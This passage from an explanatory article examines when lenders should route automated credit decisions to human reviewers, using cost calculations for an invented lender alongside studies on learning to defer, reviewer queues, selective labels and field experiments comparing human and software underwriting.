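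Lammerts and colleagues tested both assumptions on three detection models. When correct decisions received full credit, the best policy was to accept almost every machine decision. Without that credit, the best policy for posts similar to the training data was to send 20% to 32% to people, which raised the accuracy of the remaining machine decisions from about 85% to over 92%. On posts from a different source, the models did so badly that at least 98% should have gone to people. The amount of credit given for a correct decision therefore mattered more than any of the answers users gave.

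Applicants and lenders would probably also disagree about the values. For the hypothetical lender, approving someone who defaults costs nine times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. An applicant may consider a wrongful refusal the worse mistake. A threshold based on applicants' values would then send more of the likely refusals to a reviewer, including some with default probabilities well above 12%, and the lender would pay for those reviews. The hate speech survey avoided this conflict because its respondents were ordinary users and it left out the platform's costs.

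### What customers do when a person is available

People's behaviour can differ from their stated choices. In the hiring survey, 7.8% of respondents doubted that employers have the right to use AI in this way but still intended to apply to those that do. A lender therefore can't conclude from a steady flow of applications that its customers approve of the process.

A US credit union tested the effect of letting online loan applicants contact a person. In *When Self-Service Backfires*, Kinch describes the experiment, which she and Ryan Buell of Harvard Business School ran with over 300 applicants. One group heard nothing until the decision, another received text messages about their application's progress, and the third received the same messages with a loan officer's phone number and an invitation to ask questions.

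Among applicants the credit union approved for a loan, 64% of those who heard nothing took it, compared with 80% of those who had the phone number. Text messages alone did not help, with slightly fewer people taking the loan than in the group without messages. A follow-up study suggested that the messages made people more anxious by reminding them that the lender was evaluating them.

If each group had about 100 approved applicants, the margin of error on the 16-point increase is roughly 12 points in either direction. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

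Offering customers access to a person had benefits in these experiments even though very few customers used it, according to *Mitigating the Negative Effects of Customer Anxiety*. In the laboratory part, access to a person helped investors who were anxious because of the investment task itself, but not those whom a stressful film clip had made anxious beforehand.

The loan officer in this experiment answered questions but did not review decisions. A lender might therefore be able to reassure applicants by giving them a phone number to call, even if no one reads their file. But the experiment measured only whether approved applicants took their loans, so it provides no evidence about applicants who were refused, who have the most reason to want a review.

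People can also be more willing to follow advice when they know that a person helped produce it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* with customers of a large German savings bank. The customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans to other people, received advice and then decided again. One group received advice from AI alone, and another from a banker who had worked with AI and had the final say. A third group received the banker's advice without knowing that AI had played a part. The analysis included 130 customers.

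For four of the loans, the AI and the banker gave the same advice. Customers followed it 79.2% of the time when it came from the banker with AI and 68.3% when it came from AI alone. They followed the banker about as often whether or not they knew about the AI. Involving a banker had a stronger effect for riskier loans.

In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people followed the advice because a human adviser made them feel more comfortable. Customers did not seem to believe that the bankers had improved the advice, and the bankers' involvement did not reliably change its accuracy. Both versions were right about seven of the ten loans that customers saw.

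The reassurance did no harm in this case, and customers who followed the advice more closely earned more. But if a person's involvement reassures people regardless of what that person contributes, it could also work against loan applicants. A lender could make them more willing to accept a refusal by mentioning a reviewer who merely confirms the software's decision. The evidence for this is indirect, because the customers were investors who received advice rather than borrowers who received a decision.

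### Studies that varied the model's confidence

The error rate in the hiring experiment describes a system's record across all applicants, not its confidence in a single case. A model that is wrong 10% of the time can have high confidence in its decision about one applicant and low confidence in its decision about the next. To learn whether applicants are more likely to want a person involved when the model's confidence in their case is low, researchers would have to vary that confidence and let applicants choose. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done so.

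| Study | What participants did | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | Chose between hiring systems | Not varied, but the error rate was |
| Bosri and colleagues | Rated human and automated decisions | Not varied |
| Brookings | Kept or changed the decision-maker | Not varied, but accuracy was |
| Xia and colleagues | Chose when a person reviews a loan decision | Not varied |
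| Lammerts and colleagues | Valued correct, wrong and withheld decisions | Not varied, though a withheld decision implies that it was low |
| Kinch | Took or declined an approved loan | Not varied |
| Yang and colleagues | Followed or ignored investment advice | Not varied |
| *In AI We Trust?* (2019) | Rated how trustworthy a process was | Shown or left out |
| *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) | Made judgments with an AI's help | Varied |

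The last two studies answer different questions. The 2025 experiment measured how far people's judgments differed from the AI's, so its participants were in the reviewer's position rather than the applicant's.

The 2019 experiment comes closer to the applicant's point of view. Participants read about decisions made by either an AI or a person, and some descriptions included the model's confidence scores. When a person made the decision, including the scores barely changed how trustworthy participants found the process. Perhaps they assumed that the person would deal with any uncertainty. One participant did call a process with a human decision-maker untrustworthy, partly because it gave no confidence score, but thought the person was the only part worth keeping.

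A conjoint experiment on lending could directly test whether people prefer low-confidence review. Participants would choose among banks, including one where a person decides only if the model is unsure. The description would state how sure the model was about the participant's own application and how long a review takes.

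## Which decisions to send to a reviewer

The 8% and 12% limits used so far for the invented lender were placeholders, and we can calculate better ones from its costs. An application should go to a reviewer if the expected cost of review, including both the fee and the reviewer's mistakes, is lower than the expected cost of the cheaper automatic decision.

### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow worked out the oldest version of this reasoning in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A pattern recognition system may reject a case instead of classifying it. Rejecting more cases reduces errors, and Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between rejections and errors. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule in general form. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and the system rejects a case if its expected loss from answering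 is at least that high.

The rule is simplest when there are two possible answers and every error costs 1. If *p* is the probability of "yes" and *c* is the cost of rejecting, the system does the following:

- It answers "yes" if *p* is above 1 − *c*.
- It answers "no" if *p* is below *c*.
- It rejects the case otherwise.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where the system answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. The system therefore only has to determine which side of each limit a case falls on. With *c* at 0.5 or more, rejecting would never be better than choosing the more likely of the two answers, which is wrong at most half the time.

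For a lender, dollar amounts replace the 1s. The better automatic decision costs $4,500*p* or $500(1 − *p*), whichever is lower. If a review cost $40 and always gave the right answer, a lender following Chow's rule would send every applicant with a default probability between 0.9% and 92% to a reviewer and decide the rest automatically.

That result depends on two assumptions that no lender can rely on. The first is that the probabilities are exact. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as every credit model does. A lender should therefore check its limits against past results. The second is that sending a case to a reviewer always costs the same, but reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes cost more for some applicants than for others.

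### Two thresholds and a review budget

Muric and Minton start from a limit on the number of reviews, and the operator chooses the lower and upper thresholds that give the best results within it. If all errors count equally and the reviewer is always right, reviewing a case removes the model's chance of error, which is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That is 50 percentage points for a case at 50% and 10 points for a case at 90%. The best policy is therefore to review the cases closest to 50% first, so each further review goes to a case that the model was less likely to get wrong.

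They simulated 10,000 cases with most scores near 0 or 1, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each test 100 times. They measured performance mainly by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most positive cases and raises few false alarms. With 20% of cases under review, the best F1 was about 0.93, and reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller gains.

The rate of decline depends on how the scores are distributed. The researchers also applied their method to their company's own software for matching duplicate records, which is very confident about most pairs. It reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed, and nearly 0.99 with under 5%. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the results from the software's own probabilities. If the software is overconfident, its real performance is lower. All these figures are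 also too favourable because they assume a perfect reviewer.

The invented lender's review band should be centred on its 10% cut-off, not on 50%. Even in Muric and Minton's framework, the centre of the band moves if the goal is F1 instead of accuracy.

### The invented lender's review band

Suppose a review costs $40. The reviewer stops 60% of the applicants who would default and approves 80% of those who would repay. The lender then loses money on the 40% of defaulters who get through and on the 20% of good customers whom the reviewer turns away. The three options have these expected costs:

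Automatic approval = $4,500*p*

Automatic refusal = $500(1 − *p*)

Review = $40 + 0.4 × $4,500*p* + 0.2 × $500(1 − *p*) = $140 + $1,700*p*

Review is the cheapest option when *p* is between 5% and about 16.4%. At the lower limit it costs the same as approval ($4,500*p* = $140 + $1,700*p*), and at the upper limit it costs the same as refusal ($500 − $500*p* = $140 + $1,700*p*).

| Default probability | Approve | Refuse | Review | Saving from review |
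|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $90 | $490 | $174 | −$84 |
| 5% | $225 | $475 | $225 | $0 |
| 7.5% | $338 | $463 | $268 | $70 |
| 10% | $450 | $450 | $310 | $140 |
| 13.2% | $594 | $434 | $364 | $70 |
| 16.4% | $738 | $418 | $419 | About $0 |
| 30% | $1,350 | $350 | $650 | −$300 |

The saving peaks at $140 at the 10% cut-off. It falls by $28 for each percentage point below the cut-off and by $22 for each point above, so the band extends further above the cut-off than below it.

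Even the most useful review is worth only $180 before the fee, so any review that costs more than that loses money. The German risk analysts in the HIIG study typically decide one or two cases a day, so each decision must cost far more than $180. Spending that long on a case can make sense for a large loan but not for one that earns $500.

If the reviewer instead approved half of all applicants at random, review would cost $290 + $2,000*p*, which is always $40 more than the average of the costs of approving and refusing. At the cut-off, where review compares best with the automatic decisions, it would cost $490 and either automatic decision would cost $450, so there would be no review band. With these costs, a band exists only if the share of defaulters the reviewer stops and the share of repayers the reviewer approves add up to more than about 109%. The first reviewer's shares add up to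 140%, and the random reviewer's add up to 100%.

All these figures make the simplifying assumption that the reviewer is equally skilled at every default probability. A lender that measures its reviewers on all applications, including obvious ones, will probably overestimate how well they decide the close cases in the band. If real reviewers are less accurate than the figures assume, the band could shrink or disappear.

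### Learning to defer

A review band treats two applicants with the same default probability alike, even if a reviewer could help with one and not the other. Learning to defer uses data on reviewers' past decisions to tell such cases apart. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) write out the usual objective for any number of experts. With one reviewer, the loss on a single case is:

- 0 if the system decides and is right
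- 1 if the system decides and is wrong
- *c* if the system defers to the reviewer

The goal of training is to find the rule with the lowest average loss. Often, *c* is 1 if the reviewer gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise, but it can also include a fee for the review. For the invented lender, *c* would be the $40 fee, plus $4,500 if the reviewer approves someone who later defaults or $500 if the reviewer turns away someone who would have repaid. The system's own errors would also cost $4,500 or $500.

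Single-stage methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so training can focus on the cases the model will decide. Two-stage methods leave an existing model unchanged and train only the deferral rule. A bank that has already tested and documented its credit model would probably find a two-stage method easier to adopt.

In either approach, the software cannot minimise the loss directly, because most small adjustments to the rule change no decisions and so don't indicate which direction would reduce the loss. Researchers minimise a smooth substitute instead, and much of the recent theory concerns whether this leads to the right rule. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, show how a plausible substitute can fail. One expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without an extra document and 0.90 with it. A second expert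 has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the document. But the substitute multiplies each expert's two losses together, scoring the first expert at 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second at 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40. It picks the second expert, who has the lower score, because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 loss from an option that nobody would use.

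### Why a learned rule sends different cases

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes two kinds of deferral rule among its comparison methods. The simplest defers to the expert if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Others also estimate the expert's confidence and defer if it is higher than the model's.

| | Salaried, complete file | Self-employed, thin file |
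|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 10% | 4% |
| Usual confidence score | 90% | 96% |
| Future defaulters the reviewer stops | 50% | 90% |
| Future repayers the reviewer approves | 50% | 95% |
| Cost of the better automatic decision | $450 | $180 |
| Cost of review | $490 | $82 |

The reviewer has no information beyond the file for applicants like the first and does no better than chance, but can read business accounts that the model doesn't receive for applicants like the second. A band from 5% to 16.4% sends the first applicant to review, which wastes $40, and approves the second automatically, which gives up a saving of $98. A learned rule could get both right by sending only the second applicant to review, even though the model is more confident about that case.

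A system can also learn what information to give the reviewer. Montreuil and colleagues' method chooses an expert and a source of extra information together, before anyone has seen that information. It minimizes the total of expected error cost, expert's fee and information fee. Suppose the invented lender can buy bank statements for $15, and with them the reviewer stops 80% of defaulters and approves 90% of repayers. The expected cost of review is then $105 + $850*p*, and the band widens to between 2.9% and 29.3%. If the statements would add nothing new to a file, the best choice might be a review without them or no review.

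### The data that learning to defer needs

To train such a rule, a lender needs the applicant's data, the true outcome and the reviewer's decision for each past application. Standard methods for several experts require every expert's decision on every training case. Usually, though, a lender's reviewers have decided only the applications in the band, each application probably went to one analyst, and the lender knows the outcome only for loans it granted.

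*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert about each training case. It picks an expert at random, then decides whether to ask based on how much the remaining candidate deferral rules disagree about that expert. An answer that it had a one-in-ten chance of collecting counts ten times in training, so that the sample still represents all cases. On ten public datasets, the algorithm's accuracy was close to that of the standard method, and it asked experts fewer than 40% as many questions.

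Part of that reduction comes from asking at most one expert rather than all of them, which cuts the number of questions by at least half with two experts and by at least 96% with 26. The experts were also artificial. Each was always right about one class and guessed on the rest, which is much easier to learn than a loan officer's habits. DeSalvo and colleagues also assume that the true outcome of every training case is known.

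Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, route cases without a trained deferral rule by building a prediction set for each case. The model decides if the set contains one answer, and if it contains several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. A lender or hospital can add or remove experts without retraining anything, and needs only a modest set of test cases for each expert.

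The method did well on two collections of images with one of the three models that the researchers tested, and the results for the other two were similar:

| | Everyday objects: accuracy | Share sent to experts | Skin lesions: accuracy | Share sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best expert alone | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Best learned deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
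| Bary and colleagues | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

Their method used 1,500 labels per expert for the objects, while the learned methods used 50,000. On the skin lesions, the combination was clearly better than the model alone or the best expert alone, but those experts were simulated.

Bary and colleagues report that their method matches learned deferral with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. That figure is relative to a learned method that trains its model from scratch. The version that starts from an already trained model needed fewer labels to match their method, between 11,407 and 17,678. Taking the lower number, the reduction is about 87%. With plenty of labels, learned deferral was slightly more accurate on the objects.

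This method loses most of its main advantage in lending, where there are only two outcomes and every ambiguous set therefore contains the same pair, repayment and default. The system would compare all reviewers on the same task and send every doubtful case to whoever had the best overall record. It would still use prediction sets to choose the cases, but that rule doesn't distinguish a $500 error from a $4,500 one. DeCCaF, a learned method from 2024 that Bary and colleagues mention, is closer to what a lender needs because it accounts for both unequal error costs and limits on each expert's workload.

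### More good cases than reviewers can handle

The band from 5% to 16.4% contains every case worth reviewing, but there may be more of them than the staff can handle. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when a person can take only a fixed share of cases, the person should get those where their advantage over the model is largest. This holds even if the person would do better than the model on every case.

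The least confident decisions are often the wrong ones to send to a reviewer. The usual confidence score is lowest at a default probability of 50%. At that probability, review costs the invented lender $990 and automatic refusal costs $250, so each review would waste $740 and take the place of another review that could have saved $140.

Wu and colleagues express the limit as a "shadow price", the value of one more unit of a person's capacity. The system subtracts this price from the benefit of using that person, and raises the price until the workload fits. Suppose the invented lender has room only for reviews that save at least $70. The lower end of the band is then 7.5%, from $2,800*p* − $140 = $70. The upper end is about 13.2%, from $360 − $2,200*p* = $70, which makes the band half as wide as before.

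If the lender halves the band, it loses much less than half the benefit. If 1,000 applications are spread evenly between 5% and 16.4%, reviewing all of them saves $70,000. Reviewing only the 500 between 7.5% and 13.2% saves $52,500, or three quarters as much. The lender can also use the shadow price to value extra capacity. At a shadow price of $70, it could pay up to $110 for one more review, the usual $40 plus $70, without losing money.

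Wu and colleagues tested their approach on images, text and tables. In one example, two language models answered exam questions. One was right 47% of the time and the other 32%, but the weaker model did better on college chemistry, so it was worth giving it those questions. Across the datasets, including one with a human annotator and an image classifier, a system that learned what each decision-maker was good at did better than random assignment. Random assignment is easy to beat, however, and a lender would want to know how much better the system does than a band set from costs. The tests also counted all errors equally and revealed the correct answer immediately, whereas a lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

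A lender could collect a day's applications and then choose the best ones to send to a reviewer, instead of making that choice as each application arrives. In Wu and colleagues' test on bank marketing data, handling tasks in batches of 100 reduced errors slightly. Very large batches did worse because the system received the results too late. Batching would also make applicants wait longer.

### Queues

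A fixed capacity limit ignores the fact that some days are busier than others. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model reviewers as a queue, in which each new case delays those behind it. Their rule sends a case to a person if

expected cost of the automatic decision ≥ review fee + cost of the added delay

The last term grows with the backlog, so the best policy becomes more selective as the queue lengthens. Their model leaves out reviewers' mistakes, but the same term can be added to the invented lender's costs. With an empty queue and no cost of delay, the band sent to review is 5% to 16.4%. If one more case would add $70 in delay costs, the band shrinks to 7.5% to 13.2%. At $140 or more, no review is worthwhile. An applicant at 6% might therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is short but be approved automatically when it is long.

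The model may also become less reliable, for example in a recession. Wang and Rachev find that the system should then send more cases to people, provided that the extra risk of automatic decisions outweighs the expected increase in queues. In lending, the band also moves. If true default rates rise to 1.5 times what the model predicts, applicants with a real risk between 5% and 16.4% will have predictions between 3.3% and 10.9%. More of the apparently safe applicants then need a review, and some who used to get one should be refused automatically.

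No routing rule can make up for a review team that is too small. Wang and Rachev prove that if the average number of cases that must go to people exceeds what the team can handle, either the queue grows without limit or the organisation breaks its own safety standard. For example, suppose a lender must review 40 applications a day in normal times and 100 a day in bad times, and bad times make up a fifth of the year. The average is 52 a day, so a team that can handle only 50 will either fall further and further behind or break the standard.

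A team that can handle 55 cases a day will keep up on average, but its customers may be unhappy. In a bad spell of 20 working days, the backlog grows by 45 cases a day and reaches 900. Once conditions return to normal, the team can clear only 15 extra cases a day, so catching up takes another 60 working days. A lender can hire temporary staff, narrow the band or stop taking applications, but it should choose before the backlog builds up.

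*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the difficulty that the system does not know at first how reliable its confidence scores are. A language model answers questions, and the system either accepts each answer or queues the question for experts, who are always right. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round.

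With these costs, if the experts answered immediately, any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right would be worth deferring. With a queue, that limit is at most about 69%, and it falls as the backlog grows. Saketos and colleagues' experiments confirm that ignoring the queue leads to high costs when experts are slow.

The confidence score was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. It was almost useless on a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small models was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. On these questions, a policy that assumed the score was accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. Accuracy also did not always rise with agreement, so the best policy sometimes deferred an answer with more agreement and accepted one with less.

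### How a system stops learning about its mistakes

In Saketos and colleagues' setting, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the question to an expert, and only after the expert has worked through the queue. A system that relies on a few early results can therefore keep accepting wrong answers. Suppose that answers at one confidence level are right 60% of the time. The first three that experts check have a 22% chance of all being right. If they are, such a system estimates an accuracy of 100%, accepts every later answer at that level and gets no further feedback to correct its estimate.

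Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap by using a pessimistic estimate. For each confidence level, the system calculates the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the checked answers and treats it as the true accuracy. A level with few checked answers therefore looks unreliable, so the system keeps sending some questions at that level to experts until it has enough evidence. The version that used simple averages fell into the trap and had higher costs.

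Lenders have a similar problem, known as selective labels, but the missing outcomes are those of refused applicants. A lender never learns which of them would have repaid, whether the software or a reviewer refused them, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers help.

Suppose the invented lender sends its reviewers 1,000 applicants, each with a predicted default probability of 10%. The reviewers refuse 240 and approve 760, of whom 40 default. Two very different situations could produce these records.

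| | True default rate 10% | True default rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 760 approved (seen) | 40 | 40 |
| Future defaulters among the 240 refused (unseen) | 60 | 20 |
| Future repayers among the 240 refused (unseen) | 180 | 220 |
| Cost per application with review | $310 | $330 |
| Cost per application if the lender had approved everyone | $450 | $270 |

If the model's predicted default rate of 10% is right, each review saves the lender $140. If the true rate is 6%, each review costs it $60 compared with approving everyone. In both cases, 5.3% of the approved loans default, well below 10%, so managers would probably credit the reviewers. A calibration check might show which rate is right, but the lender can't do a proper one on past data if it never lent to the applicants reviewers refused.

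Learning to defer has the same weakness. If the training data contain only granted loans, they include the risky applicants whom reviewers approved and who then defaulted, but none of those whom reviewers rejected. The system may then rate reviewers as poor at spotting risk and stop sending them cases.

### Checking a random sample of confident decisions

Reviewers who see only low-confidence decisions miss the mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and they can't tell from their queue that those mistakes exist. The lender therefore also needs to check a random sample of high-confidence decisions.

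A lender can check its automatic refusals by having a person read a random sample of the files. This is the only check that would reliably catch applicants like the man whose severance payment did not fit the bank's form, and it gives results within days. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applications a year and spends $8,000 reviewing 200 of them at random. If six contain a serious error in the data, about 300 of the year's refusals probably do. If none do, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, or 150 refusals a year.

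Automatic approvals need this check too. The lender will eventually see their errors in repayment records, but by then it may have approved thousands more loans based on the same faulty data.

A reviewer can't tell from a file whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, the lender has to grant some loans at random to people it would normally refuse, as the lender in Kozodoi and colleagues' study did. If the model correctly predicts that 20% of a group will default, the invented lender would lose $500 per loan on average, or $100,000 on 200 loans. The observed default rate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious mistake in the model's prediction. If the true rate were 7%, the 200 loans would earn about $30,000 instead, and the lender would have found a group of good customers.

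Smaller loans would reduce the cost, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. The lender also has to consider that some borrowers in such a test will default and damage their credit records.

The same method can show whether reviewers help. The lender in the example could grant loans to 50 of the 240 refused applicants, chosen at random. About 12 or 13 of the 50 would default if the reviewers were picking out the risky applicants, and about four if they were mostly turning away good customers.

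If employees pick files because they look odd, the sample will contain more errors per file, but it can't show how common errors are overall. A lender can still check some groups more often than others, such as 1% of ordinary refusals and 10% of those from a group with few repayment records, as long as it sets the rates in advance and picks at random within each group. To estimate the overall error rate, it then counts each ordinary file 100 times and each of the others ten times, the same correction that DeSalvo and colleagues use in training. Saketos and colleagues' pessimistic rule suggests checking most often where the lender has the least evidence that the model's confidence is justified.

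## Whether reviewers improve uncertain decisions

The invented lender profits from review only if the share of defaulters its reviewer stops plus the share of repayers the reviewer approves exceeds about 109%. Low-confidence review therefore rests on the factual premise that people decide better than the model when it is unsure.

A reviewer may improve an uncertain decision by using information that the model lacks, such as a new job contract. A reviewer may also draw a better conclusion from the same file, for example by noticing that a drop in income coincides with parental leave. Contact with the applicant may help too, because the reviewer can ask about an odd payment and judge the answer. A lender that relies on contact has to pay for long conversations, which a second reading of the file doesn't require.

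Human review may not always improve uncertain decisions, because some cases are hard for the model only because they are hard for anyone, and a person may do even worse than the model on them.

### Two million car loan applications

One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. It randomly assigned each application to the software or a person, with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared the results in *Rise of the Machines*. According to Jansen and colleagues' conference slides (2021), the experiment covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans.

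The loans that the software underwrote earned a profit 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% earned on loans that people underwrote. The software's loans were also 1.6 points less likely to default, although their interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

The researchers then measured each loan's complexity, meaning how far a forecast of default was likely to miss. People matched the software on simple, low-risk loans and fell behind on complex ones. For borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, the software's profit advantage was 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. When the analysis included both complexity and the likelihood of default, the advantage grew reliably only with complexity. The premise of low-confidence review implies that the gap should narrow on hard cases, but at this lender it widened.

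This is the strongest evidence against the premise, but it isn't conclusive. The underwriters replaced the software instead of reviewing its output. The lender bought its loans from dealerships, so the underwriters probably had little contact with borrowers. The complexity measure resembles the usual confidence score, since forecasts of default tend to have the largest errors when default and repayment are about equally likely. This means complex loans are not necessarily the ones close to the lender's cut-off.

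Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender competed for loans in auctions and placed restrictions on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved an unusually large number of risky borrowers just below that limit, at low interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for those made by the software than for those made by underwriters. A reviewer with no incentive to win business might have done better.

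People's limited ability to weigh many facts at once is probably another cause. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) found that a machine-learning model processed the recorded data on small-business borrowers much better than loan officers did. The officers used fewer facts, combined them in simpler ways and gave more weight to striking ones.

### Officers who interview the applicant

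At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, AI has made recommendations and officers have made the final decisions. The company brought officers back partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how far the AI could offset high risks by charging more. It also wanted to reach businesses for which soft information (facts and impressions that are hard to record as data) seemed more important.

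*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 of the company's officers approved in 2024. The AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and what its amount, interest rate and term should be. An officer then spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application.

The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, 8.6% more than the 12,109 yuan the researchers calculated it would have earned on the AI's terms. But the officers approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, at lower interest rates and for longer periods. Relative to the amount lent, they added only about 0.2 percentage points of profit, before subtracting their pay. On about 43% of loans, their changes reduced the profit.

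The AI's profit is hypothetical, and the assumptions behind it could bias the comparison either way. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans in the sample. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent that money to other customers at its average interest rate, with the same default rate. This leaves out any benefit from the AI avoiding bad borrowers. But they also assume that customers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates, which favors the AI. Defaults matter less here than elsewhere because this company nearly always recovers the principal, sometimes by pressuring the borrower's relatives and business associates.

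The profit officers added also varied widely between cases. The table shows how much more or less they added in particular circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the applicant's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are unusually long | +0.37 |
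| Officer asked for records the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and applicant come from the same place | −1.00 |
| Applicant has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The gains occurred when a conversation could bring out facts that a credit file may not contain. For example, one officer recorded that an applicant's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The largest loss occurred with borrowers who owed money to several lenders. Chen and colleagues regard these loans as more complex and better suited to the AI, a view that fits the car lender's results.

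These are correlations, and the positive ones may be too high. An officer who found something alarming in the meeting could refuse the loan. The company doesn't keep data on refused applications, so the notes in the sample come only from meetings that went well enough for approval. The home-town result is more convincing because the company assigns applications to officers at random.

In July 2024, the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and their recent default rate when it evaluated them. Notes about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and the harm from home-town ties shrank. But officers lost more when they asked for records the AI had already processed or dealt with borrowers who had several lenders. Chen and colleagues think officers who felt more responsible for loan quality also relied less on the AI.

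### Information that the software cannot get

Suppliers who let customers pay later are lenders, and they often know their customers well. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 such lenders, which together had nearly 500,000 customers. Credit2B gave all the lenders a machine-generated credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, a random half also received a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

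Lenders with the slider set limits further from the recommended ones, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. The gain appeared only among very opaque borrowers, meaning private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms on social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it.

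The paper's abstract applies the null result to borrowers that lenders have traditionally classified as opaque. This is not a contradiction, because the traditional category includes all small private firms. Costello and colleagues argue that the software can now learn about many of these firms from newer sources of data, so a lender's private knowledge adds something only for the rest. If they are right, the benefit of review will shrink further as models gain access to more data.

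When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales. A supplier may find the extra sales worth the risk, but a consumer lender has no goods to sell and so wouldn't get that benefit.

Of the lending studies, this one best supports sending thin-file applicants to a person, provided that the person knows something about them. A supplier sees a customer's orders and may visit the premises, whereas a loan reviewer usually starts with only the file. The experiment also covered only the three months after the slider's release, and one of its outcomes was the later score from Credit2B's own model. The paper discloses that Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

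### A second reading of the same file

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) argue that reviewers can add something even without new information. They used data from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, a US platform that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification after its algorithm had assessed them. They compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles who differed only in whether a person had reviewed them.

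Borrowers whom a person had reviewed paid significantly higher interest rates, and the reviewers' adjustments helped predict defaults beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted. This could be because reviewers identified riskier borrowers or because higher rates made the loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate the two explanations, and concluded that reviewers had mostly identified riskier borrowers.

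The claim that reviewers used the same information as the algorithm is less convincing. Verification normally means checking documents, and a reviewer who has seen a payslip knows more than the algorithm does. This extra information might explain the result as well as a different interpretation of the same information does.

An adjustment can also contain useful information and still make the decision worse. Suppose the invented lender's model gives two applicants each an 8% probability of default, when the true figures are 7% and 9%. A cautious reviewer raises the estimates to 11% and 13%. Unlike the model, the reviewer has ranked the applicants correctly, but the lender now refuses both and loses an expected profit of $200. Woo and colleagues think some of the increases reflected caution.

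*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected the algorithm's errors. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right. People corrected it best when its output seemed inconsistent. For example, an evaluator might become suspicious if the software recommended refusing a loan but listed mostly strengths. Seeing the algorithm's reasons did not make people disagree with it much more often, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. Too much disagreement made decisions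 worse. The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant rise in approved loans that defaulted.

The amount of information reviewers have also seems to matter. In Lu and Zhang's experiment at a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. By contrast, Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, who worked from simplified files without explanations, were less accurate than the AI alone.

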